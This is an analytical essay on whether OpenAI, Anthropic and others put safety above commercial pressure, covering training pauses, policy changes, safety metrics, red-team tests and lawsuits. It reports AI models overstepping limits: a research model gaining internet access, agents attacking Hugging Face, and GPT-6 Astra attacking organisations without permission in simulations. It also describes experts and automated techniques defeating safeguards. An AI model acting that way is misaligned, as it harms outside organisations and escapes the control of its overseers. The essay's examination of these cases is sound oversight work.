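OpenAI has stopped work on its most advanced models twice in recent months. Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model learns from rewards for success. On 20 September, OpenAI stopped all training and testing of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November post, OpenAI says it now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

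OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $20.9 billion in the third quarter, or $227 million a day. If a fifth of that went to the work it stopped, the 11 days from 20 September cost it about $500 million in idle computers and staff time. That share is a guess, and the real loss was smaller if OpenAI used the computers for something else. OpenAI also lost 11 days on that work while competing closely with other companies.

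The pauses were a real sacrifice, but a selfish company might have made it too. OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and another escape could have brought lawsuits, new laws and frightened customers. Engineers also needed to find out what had happened before they could trust their own test results. The pauses show that OpenAI will lose time when a danger is visible and could hurt the company. They are weaker evidence of how it treats harm to individual users, which is less visible and does OpenAI less damage. OpenAI might have needed a second pause so soon after the first because the August repairs were inadequate, or because it had become quicker to notice trouble.

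Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is better evidence of restraint. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials had threatened the designation before Anthropic gave its final answer, so the company knew the risk when it refused.

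Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the courts rule, and tells them that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case.

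A selfish company would probably have signed. The Pentagon contract was small, worth at most $200 million, but the designation endangered sales to other agencies and to every company that works for the military. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to refuse. It recruits researchers who care about such limits, some customers may have admired the refusal, and if a model had misidentified a target, its maker would have shared the disgrace. Although Anthropic could not have counted on it in February, the company kept growing despite the dispute, and its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

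In this case, Anthropic resisted a customer's demand that would have made its product more dangerous to people outside the company. This differs from slowing its own research or making its chatbot less attractive to subscribers. A company may refuse to allow uses it considers immoral and still give in to competitive pressure to develop AI faster.

### Anthropic's weaker promise

In the month of its refusal, Anthropic weakened the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version, from 2025, described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. If a model crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to restrict it or stop.

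The earlier version also had an exception that many accounts leave out. If a competitor reached the same threshold with weaker safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop unless a careless rival gave it a reason to continue. The rewritten policy lets it decide case by case, and its only firm promise to delay applies under conditions that depend on its rivals. The new policy is stricter in one respect. Sharma notes that the board and the trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the danger anyway. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the other decisions.

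Competition clearly influenced the change, because Anthropic cites other developers' behaviour as a reason for it. It is less clear whether investors did. Anthropic was a few months from filing preliminary papers for its listing, and a rule that could have forced it to stop selling its best model would have worried buyers of its shares. But experience with the old policy may also have been a reason, as the company says, because thresholds are difficult to write in advance for a technology that keeps changing. A company might also prefer to drop a promise it no longer expects to keep than to break it later.

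An investigator choosing between these explanations would need to know whether Anthropic was close to a threshold that the old policy would have enforced. If it has since released a model that the old rules would have held back, the change earned money and exposed the public to more risk. If every release since February would have passed under the old rules, the public has so far lost only the reassurance those rules gave.

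### Researchers who left or lost their jobs

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. But he considered current models low-risk and stayed at the company.

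Resigning two months before the largest stock market listing in history is costly, especially for anyone still due shares, so Coxon's sincerity is easy to believe. That does not make the criticism correct, and the public warning was about the companies' general conduct more than any one decision made for revenue. Coxon and Hubinger may mainly disagree about whether a careful person can do more good inside such a company or outside it. Coxon's account is consistent with commercial pressure, but also with a belief that no private company should build this technology, however it is funded.

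David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Robinson's complaint is worth investigating because somebody in that job would have seen how the company turned test results into public claims. However, haste, bad management or personal conflict can break a culture, as can the pursuit of money.

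On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

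Several explanations fit these facts. The researchers may have broken a rule that was reasonable because OpenAI has secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. Managers may have enforced a reasonable rule selectively, punishing critics for conduct they would have overlooked in others. Or OpenAI may have wanted to keep embarrassing findings from an evaluator. The rules, the messages to METR and the company's treatment of similar breaches by other employees would help to distinguish these explanations, but none of this evidence is public in enough detail.

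The three dismissed employees said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. In the Grok and Tumbler Ridge cases, employees were the first to see the danger. If other OpenAI employees conclude that talking to an outside evaluator can end a career, the company will learn less about its own faults, even if it had good reason to dismiss these three.

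Public evidence about both companies is also selective. OpenAI announces a pause but has no reason to announce that it skipped a test. Former employees describe the decisions that troubled them and rarely mention the times a manager accepted their advice.

### How much goes to safety?

Budget figures would be harder to cherry-pick than anecdotes, but useful ones are scarce. OpenAI made the best-known promise in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that safety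 had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it acquired later. If the company's capacity grew tenfold, the full amount promised to the team would be 2% of the total.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a public benefit fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Only the part that pays for safety work counts as safety spending, because gifts to other good causes do not make a chatbot safer.

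Even an honest company could report very different shares for the same staff. Suppose it employs 5,000 people.

| What the company counts as safety | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research on catastrophic risks | 150 | 3% |
| The above, plus monitoring for abuse and protecting children | 400 | 8% |
| The above, plus cybersecurity | 900 | 18% |
| The above, plus making models accurate and reliable | 1,900 | 38% |

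Each definition is defensible. A bank that buys the model would include reliability, because wrong answers can cost it money. The parents of a suicidal teenager would care most about the 250 people who work on abuse and child protection, and perhaps only about the few who read alarming conversations. Computing power is even harder to divide, because the same training run can make a model both more useful to subscribers and less likely to help someone build a weapon.

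The percentage spent on safety can also mislead when a company grows quickly. If total spending triples and safety spending doubles, safety's share falls by a third even though more people are working on the problem. Whether the increase is enough depends on how much the danger has grown. American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose what it spends on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety. Anthropic's shareholders will therefore see its earnings every quarter, but the company can choose whether to tell them what it spent on safety.

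## Whether safeguards are improving, and by what measure

A budget shows how much a company spends on safety, but users and bystanders care about how many of them get hurt and how badly. The companies say their safeguards keep improving while their critics point to new victims, and both can be right.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week. A year later its maker has halved that rate, but four times as many people use the chatbot. The newer model can also do more, so each failure causes three times as much damage on average.

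| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 400 million | Four times as many |
| Victims per million users each week | 1 | 0.5 | Half as many |
| Total victims each week | 100 | 200 | Twice as many |
| Average loss per victim | $1 million | $3 million | Three times as much |
| Total loss each week | $100 million | $600 million | Six times as much |

A parent deciding whether to let a child use the chatbot needs to know how often it causes harm and how severe that harm is. The total harm matters more for deciding what the company should do next. A filter that halves the remaining harm would have spared 50 people a week in the first year and would spare 100 in the second, for about the same development cost. Under Learned Hand's formula, a growing company may therefore have to take precautions that it could reasonably have skipped when it was smaller.

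Few figures show the total harm that occurs in the real world. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. Most of the evidence consists of rates measured in tests, so it matters who ran each test and what they stood to gain.

### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the earlier estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Those estimates describe a single week. The post also reports that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which was 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

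These percentages measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Some of them would have been just as ill without it, and it may have helped others. The estimates are also uncertain, because OpenAI has to accept false alarms to catch rare cases. If its software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would make up more than two-thirds of the 0.07%.

ChatGPT's replies to these users are better evidence about safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update on 3 October 2025 meant to help the chatbot recognise and support people in distress. OpenAI measured the result in three ways.

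| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated reduction in actual use compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Score of August's GPT-5 on automated tests | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Score after the October update | 92% | 91% | 97% |

OpenAI defined what counted as a bad reply, ran the tests and published the results two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, so it had a lot to gain from good numbers. The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive, because people with medical training compared more than 1,800 replies. But the clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network of doctors and psychologists, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

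The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that it built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of difficult conversations, at random. If engineers build a test from 1,000 conversations in which the old model failed, the old model will score zero and the new model about 90%, although the new model is no safer. The effect in OpenAI's tests was smaller, since the older model passed some of them. Such tests are useful to engineers, but a company that always builds them from its last model's failures will report progress with almost every release.

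If OpenAI's estimate for actual use is right, user growth has not cancelled out the improvement. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, about 25% more than a year earlier. If the share of users in distress stayed the same and bad replies remained 65% rarer, the total number of bad replies fell by about 56%. The number of users would have had to almost triple to offset the improvement. OpenAI's figures therefore support its claim both in total and per user, but they cover only replies, not injuries.

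Two university laboratories, neither of which sells a chatbot, also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models in October 2025. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford laboratory, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition. An MIT laboratory that had previously studied ChatGPT users with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

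According to Vasan, GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. The MIT team found that it responded poorly when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Both weaknesses matter most for the heaviest users, who had the worst outcomes in the earlier study. OpenAI reports reliability above 95% in difficult long conversations. If that means 5% of replies to dangerous requests fail, and failures are independent, a user who makes 14 such requests has about an even chance of getting at least one bad reply.

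OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise danger that builds up over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. OpenAI ran this test too, but the result weakens a common excuse for delay, because a company should lose few subscribers over a safeguard that users don't notice.

### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

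The same chatbot can look much worse on a test that covers more mental health conditions. Common Sense Media (2025) found in November that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but all four still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and settings for accounts the company knows or suspects belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* welcomed the idea but said the group had not yet tested the product. By 8 October the group had rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

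Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, the study behind the rating, is more informative than the rating. Testers gave ChatGPT the same prompts before and after the launch, more than 4,000 in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline.

| Share of replies to those 201 prompts that | Before the launch | After |
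|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

The drop from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could be chance. The drop in replies that named a hotline, about 20 prompts, is harder to dismiss as chance. The share of replies that named one fell from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression and from 88% to 77% for those about suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for those about substance use.

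Fewer hotline referrals are not always worse. In 2025 Vasan praised GPT-5 for giving specific advice where a generic chatbot would only recommend a hotline, and Common Sense Media's own clinical reviewers judged much of the new advice sound. They also found that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, none of which called for them. But referrals to professionals fell as well, and ChatGPT almost stopped asking questions that could reveal how much danger a teenager was in. The share of its replies to these 201 prompts that contained a question fell from virtually all before the launch to 13% afterwards.

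The parental alerts performed worst. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts begin only about three hours after a parent links an account. That may explain some of the failures, but testers had linked some of the accounts more than three hours before the conversations. On an older account, alerts about suicide and about eating disorders arrived within an hour of the conversation. Similar alerts had taken three hours and three days before the launch, so alert delivery had become faster.

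Teenagers who register as adults may get none of these protections. Testers sent about 1,000 messages over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the age, but it never switched to the teen settings.

Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety, and alarming results help its cause. But it let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors and published results that favour the company, including ChatGPT's consistent refusal of sexual role-play. The main weakness of the test design is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences in results. This matters to engineers but much less to parents, because they get the model and the settings together.

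The group's ratings are a poor measure of whether safeguards are improving. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* cites an overall rating of "moderate" for ChatGPT. That rating went to "high" in October 2025 and "unacceptable" a year later. Over the same period, the tests became stricter, and the group merged the overall rating with a separate one for mental health support, which had already been "unacceptable" in November 2025. The group warns that the two years' assessments do not directly measure change in the product.

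Automated safeguards also depend on people to act on what the software finds. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of ChatGPT messages. If 0.15% of a billion users show signs of suicidal planning each week, and a reviewer can read 500 conversations a week, OpenAI would need 3,000 reviewers to read one conversation from each of those users. If software could reliably pick out the most dangerous 1%, 30 reviewers would be enough. A small team therefore doesn't prove neglect, but a team that falls behind needs more people or better software.

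### Misuse that the company caught

Outsiders cannot search Claude's conversations for misuse, so they depend on Anthropic to report what it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: hacking, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means copying one model's abilities into another.

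The misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more powerful Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned distillation. Their stronger safeguards may have kept criminals away. But these models are also newer, so criminals had less time to misuse them, and some misuse may have gone undetected.

The number of cases Anthropic disrupts cannot show whether its safeguards are improving, because nobody knows how many it missed. Suppose criminals run 100 operations in one year and 300 in the next, while a company raises its detection rate from 20% to 30%. It disrupts 20 operations in the first year and 90 in the second, but the number it misses rises from 80 to 210. The company sees only the increase from 20 to 90, which could reflect better detection, more crime or both. Anthropic's report also does not give a complete count of the cases the company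 caught, because it selected the most notable and novel ones.

A company could estimate what it misses by comparing its findings with someone else's. If security firms independently discovered 40 operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already caught ten of them, its estimated detection rate would be 25%. That estimate would probably be too high, because operations that are easy for one investigator to find are usually easy for another.

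Anthropic also does not always stop operations in time. In a case that it links to Russian espionage, the attackers obtained more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. If Anthropic published how long each operation ran before the company stopped it, readers could judge its safeguards better than they can from the number of cases.

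Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that, in newly developed tests, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. This included knowingly giving small amounts of help with work on chemical weapons. Anthropic gains from looking vigilant, and it published these results while planning its stock market listing. But a company has little reason to invent a finding that counts against it, so this is good evidence that newer models do not become safer in every respect.

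Safeguards also have to improve just to keep up with models' capabilities. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had placed looser biological safeguards on its 2025 models because it judged them unable to give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has restricted them more tightly. The public may still be no safer than before if the danger has grown as much as the protection.

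### Resistance to deliberate attack

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests safeguards by having experts try to get past them. It sells no AI model, so it has less reason than a developer to overstate how well safeguards work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's, roughly a 40-fold increase.

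This is the strongest independent evidence that some safeguards have improved. But it covers only two systems and concerns biological misuse, which is among the areas that companies defend best. The AI Security Institute found much less progress against other kinds of misuse and in open models, and its experts eventually defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that also worked against the best-defended systems. Expert hours also measure only the time to the first success. Whoever finds a way past a safeguard can share it, and others can use it until the company closes the gap.

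More capable models were not reliably harder to misuse, and differences in capability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a company puts into developing, testing and deploying them. If an attack takes seven hours against one company's model and minutes against a competitor's equally capable model, the competitor cannot blame the whole difference on the limits of the science.

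Meanwhile, the harm that a failed safeguard could allow is growing. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested the models on its hardest simulated company network. Both models found a way in, although the institute had not deliberately left one. The test shows what kind of attack the safeguards need to prevent, though it did not measure how well they work when switched on.

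Training is a safeguard too, and on one measure it seems to have become less effective. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether a model would attack organisations it had no permission to attack. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, in 29.2% of simulations according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). The institute had again turned off the filters designed to block such behaviour, so the public version should do it less often, but OpenAI's filters had more attempted attacks to block than they did with its earlier models.

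The institute's independence is limited in practice because it needs the companies' help to test unreleased models or switch off their safeguards. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The December tests suggest that OpenAI was still cooperating to some extent. Even so, a company that can refuse a test has some control over which results the public sees.

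### Steady progress or reaction to scandal?

If safeguards improved continuously, fixes would arrive whether or not a company was in trouble. Several of OpenAI's came soon after public pressure.

| Public pressure | What OpenAI did | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about flattery, from 25 April 2025 | Changed ChatGPT's instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day | 2 to 3 days |
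| Raine lawsuit, late August 2025 | Promised safeguards for teenagers and people in distress on 2 September | About a week |
| The same lawsuit | Introduced parental controls in September | About a month or less |
| The same lawsuit | Updated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress on 3 October | More than 5 weeks |
| Common Sense Media's poor ratings, October and November 2025 | Said in January 2026 that it would automatically apply teen settings to users it judged to be under 18 | About 2 months |

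OpenAI made its promise of 2 September after accounts of harm had accumulated, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Senator Cassidy added to the pressure that autumn, writing to the company that it was unacceptable for AI tools to lack robust policies against encouraging harm. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI introduced age prediction and parental tools. When several American states investigated the company in 2026, it cited both in its defence, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

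The timing of OpenAI's fixes is weaker evidence than it seems that bad publicity prompted them, because the company gets bad publicity so often. If alarming stories about ChatGPT appeared at random, once a fortnight on average, an unrelated fix would still have a 63% chance of following one within two weeks. Some safety work also clearly began before the Raines sued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues in June 2025 what his team was doing to protect vulnerable users. The company also released GPT-5, which outside researchers found safer, shortly before the lawsuit.

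A more revealing measure is whether a fix could have come sooner. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the lawsuit. Either engineers were already building them, which supports the company's account, or the controls were quick to build, which makes it hard to explain why a service with hundreds of millions of users had gone without them. The delay in testing is harder to defend, because OpenAI had reason to measure emotional reliance before the lawsuit. It added this to its standard safety tests only in October 2025, five years after its staff had argued about Replika and about a year after it began its own study of users' attachment to ChatGPT.

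David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned, thinks this pattern follows from the company's method. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him calling iterative deployment a form of trial and error that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He adds that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replies that it keeps improving its safety measures, but this does not contradict him, because a company can learn from every failure and still have larger failures later.

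The evidence from OpenAI fits continuous work whose priorities changed when the public noticed a problem. xAI was more clearly reacting to pressure, since it blocked Grok's abusive image edits only after governments had begun to intervene. Biological safeguards are the main exception. Anthropic tightened its own because its models had become more capable, not in response to a lawsuit, and the UK institute found the clearest progress in safeguards against biological misuse. The companies had published plans for biological catastrophes before any occurred, but they had made no comparable plans for lonely or suicidal users, and the most visible fixes for those users came after people had died.

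## Whether lawsuits, insurance and regulation change the incentives

A company that repairs its chatbot only after a public outcry might act sooner if it had to pay for every injury. In the simple model described earlier, a company that paid for all the harm it caused spent twice as much on safety as one that paid for a quarter of it. Lawsuits can close part of this gap in safety spending, and insurers and regulators can close more of it, but none of them covers every kind of harm.

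### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's office accused the company and Sam Altman of putting "speed to market and commercial gain" ahead of users' safety (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The state alleges negligence, deceptive or unfair trade practices and violations of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). A federal judge returned the case to the Florida courts in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

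Later that month the state asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safety guardrails and to bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT. The state also wants the chatbot to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. In its motion, the state notes that OpenAI's leaders had called for outside restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

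On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The states seek penalties, damages and orders to change ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Texas sued nine days later, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman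 Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The call for industry-wide rules is a fair objection to Florida's injunction, because an order that stopped only OpenAI from building new models would leave its rivals free to continue. The objection is weak against the demand that OpenAI describe ChatGPT's safety accurately, which would place little burden on an honest company.

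All these cases are at an early stage. They differ from the families' suits because a state can win on deception by showing that the company misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. State law also often sets a fine for each violation. TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case* reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faced a penalty of up to $375 million in New Mexico, at $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. Few of the people affected would have sued over $5,000. However, a company can avoid a charge of deception by promising less, which protects a teenager only if parents notice the change and act on it.

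The states may also obtain evidence that outsiders lack. On 12 June New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena demands records on advertising and on how the company keeps users engaged, as well as details of ChatGPT's sycophancy. These records could help show why OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm.

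### What Meta agreed to

The closest precedent is the states' dispute with Meta over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. The states sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed the platforms to encourage compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the risks. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and eight days later Meta agreed to settle while denying wrongdoing.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts Meta's main agreement at up to $17.1 billion, with more than $1 billion for Texas in a separate deal. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that only about $12 billion of the main sum is guaranteed. Meta owes most of the rest only if its competitors accept similar duties and payments.

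Meta must also change its services. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block between midnight and 6 am, which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff and internal data will check compliance. But Bansal and Hendrix quote an expert who expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. If so, parents could not judge the results for themselves.

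The guaranteed payments come to $1.2 billion a year over ten years, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. A technology law scholar writing for Fortune (2026) likened the full settlement to a 1% tax. Techopedia cites a Reuters report that Meta's shares rose 2.3% on the news. Investors had feared much worse because the four states at trial were seeking about $200 billion, so the rise does not show that the lawsuit did Meta no harm.

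Comparing the settlement to a tax also overstates its effect on Meta's incentives. A tax on the hours teenagers spend on Instagram would give Meta a reason to reduce them, whereas a fixed payment for past conduct stays the same however Meta behaves next year. The settlement changes future incentives through its enforceable limits and by showing other companies that they could face a similar bill.

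The clause about rivals is the most relevant part for AI. If Google's YouTube and TikTok accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers drops to one hour and its night block grows to nine hours. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, notes in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that this would reduce the disadvantage of being the only strict platform. Meta urged both rivals in an open letter to adopt the measures, although it would owe about $5 billion more if they also paid. Either Meta thinks being the only careful company is very expensive, or it did not expect its rivals to agree. Calvert also reports the criticism that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a large company uses a settlement to impose costs on its competitors.

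### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

An AI company can try to end a case early by arguing that the US Constitution protects what its chatbot writes. The best-known ruling on this point came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over her son's death. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also let Garcia proceed with the claim that the app was a defective product, but only where it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

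No higher court is likely to review that ruling. Calvert (2026) writes in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that news broke in January 2026 of likely settlements in Garcia's case and others. The defendants included Character.AI, two of its founders and Google. A settlement spares a family years of litigation, but the next family to sue has to argue the same questions again.

Calvert believes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbot output. If he is right, most negligence claims over a chatbot's words would fail unless the words met the test for incitement, which means they were both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Book publishers already have broad protection. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, ruling that the publisher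 had no duty to check the book's contents.

The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that has information about its reader. The encyclopedia's publisher sold everyone the same text, whereas ChatGPT writes a new reply to someone who may have just mentioned suicide. The free speech argument is stronger for plain facts. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI says chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a widow's reply that the First Amendment cannot protect the company's conduct. Claims about missing age checks or parental alerts may survive even if the free speech defence succeeds, because a court can decide them without judging anything the chatbot wrote.

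### Section 230

Social media companies have long relied on Section 230, a provision of a 1996 American law. It says that a service is not to be treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

The same law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. ChatGPT composes its own replies, so the most natural reading is that OpenAI is at least partly responsible for them and Section 230 does not apply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Character.AI did not use the defence when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. A company could still argue that a user supplied the essential content, for instance when a chatbot summarises a web page. *OpenAI and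 the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, treats the question as open and suggests that Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI might lead to a ruling.

The two defences are hard to combine, because OpenAI would have to claim the words as its own free speech while arguing under Section 230 that they came from somebody else. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok's video recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. An AI company can avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Judge Conway allowed Character.AI to do.

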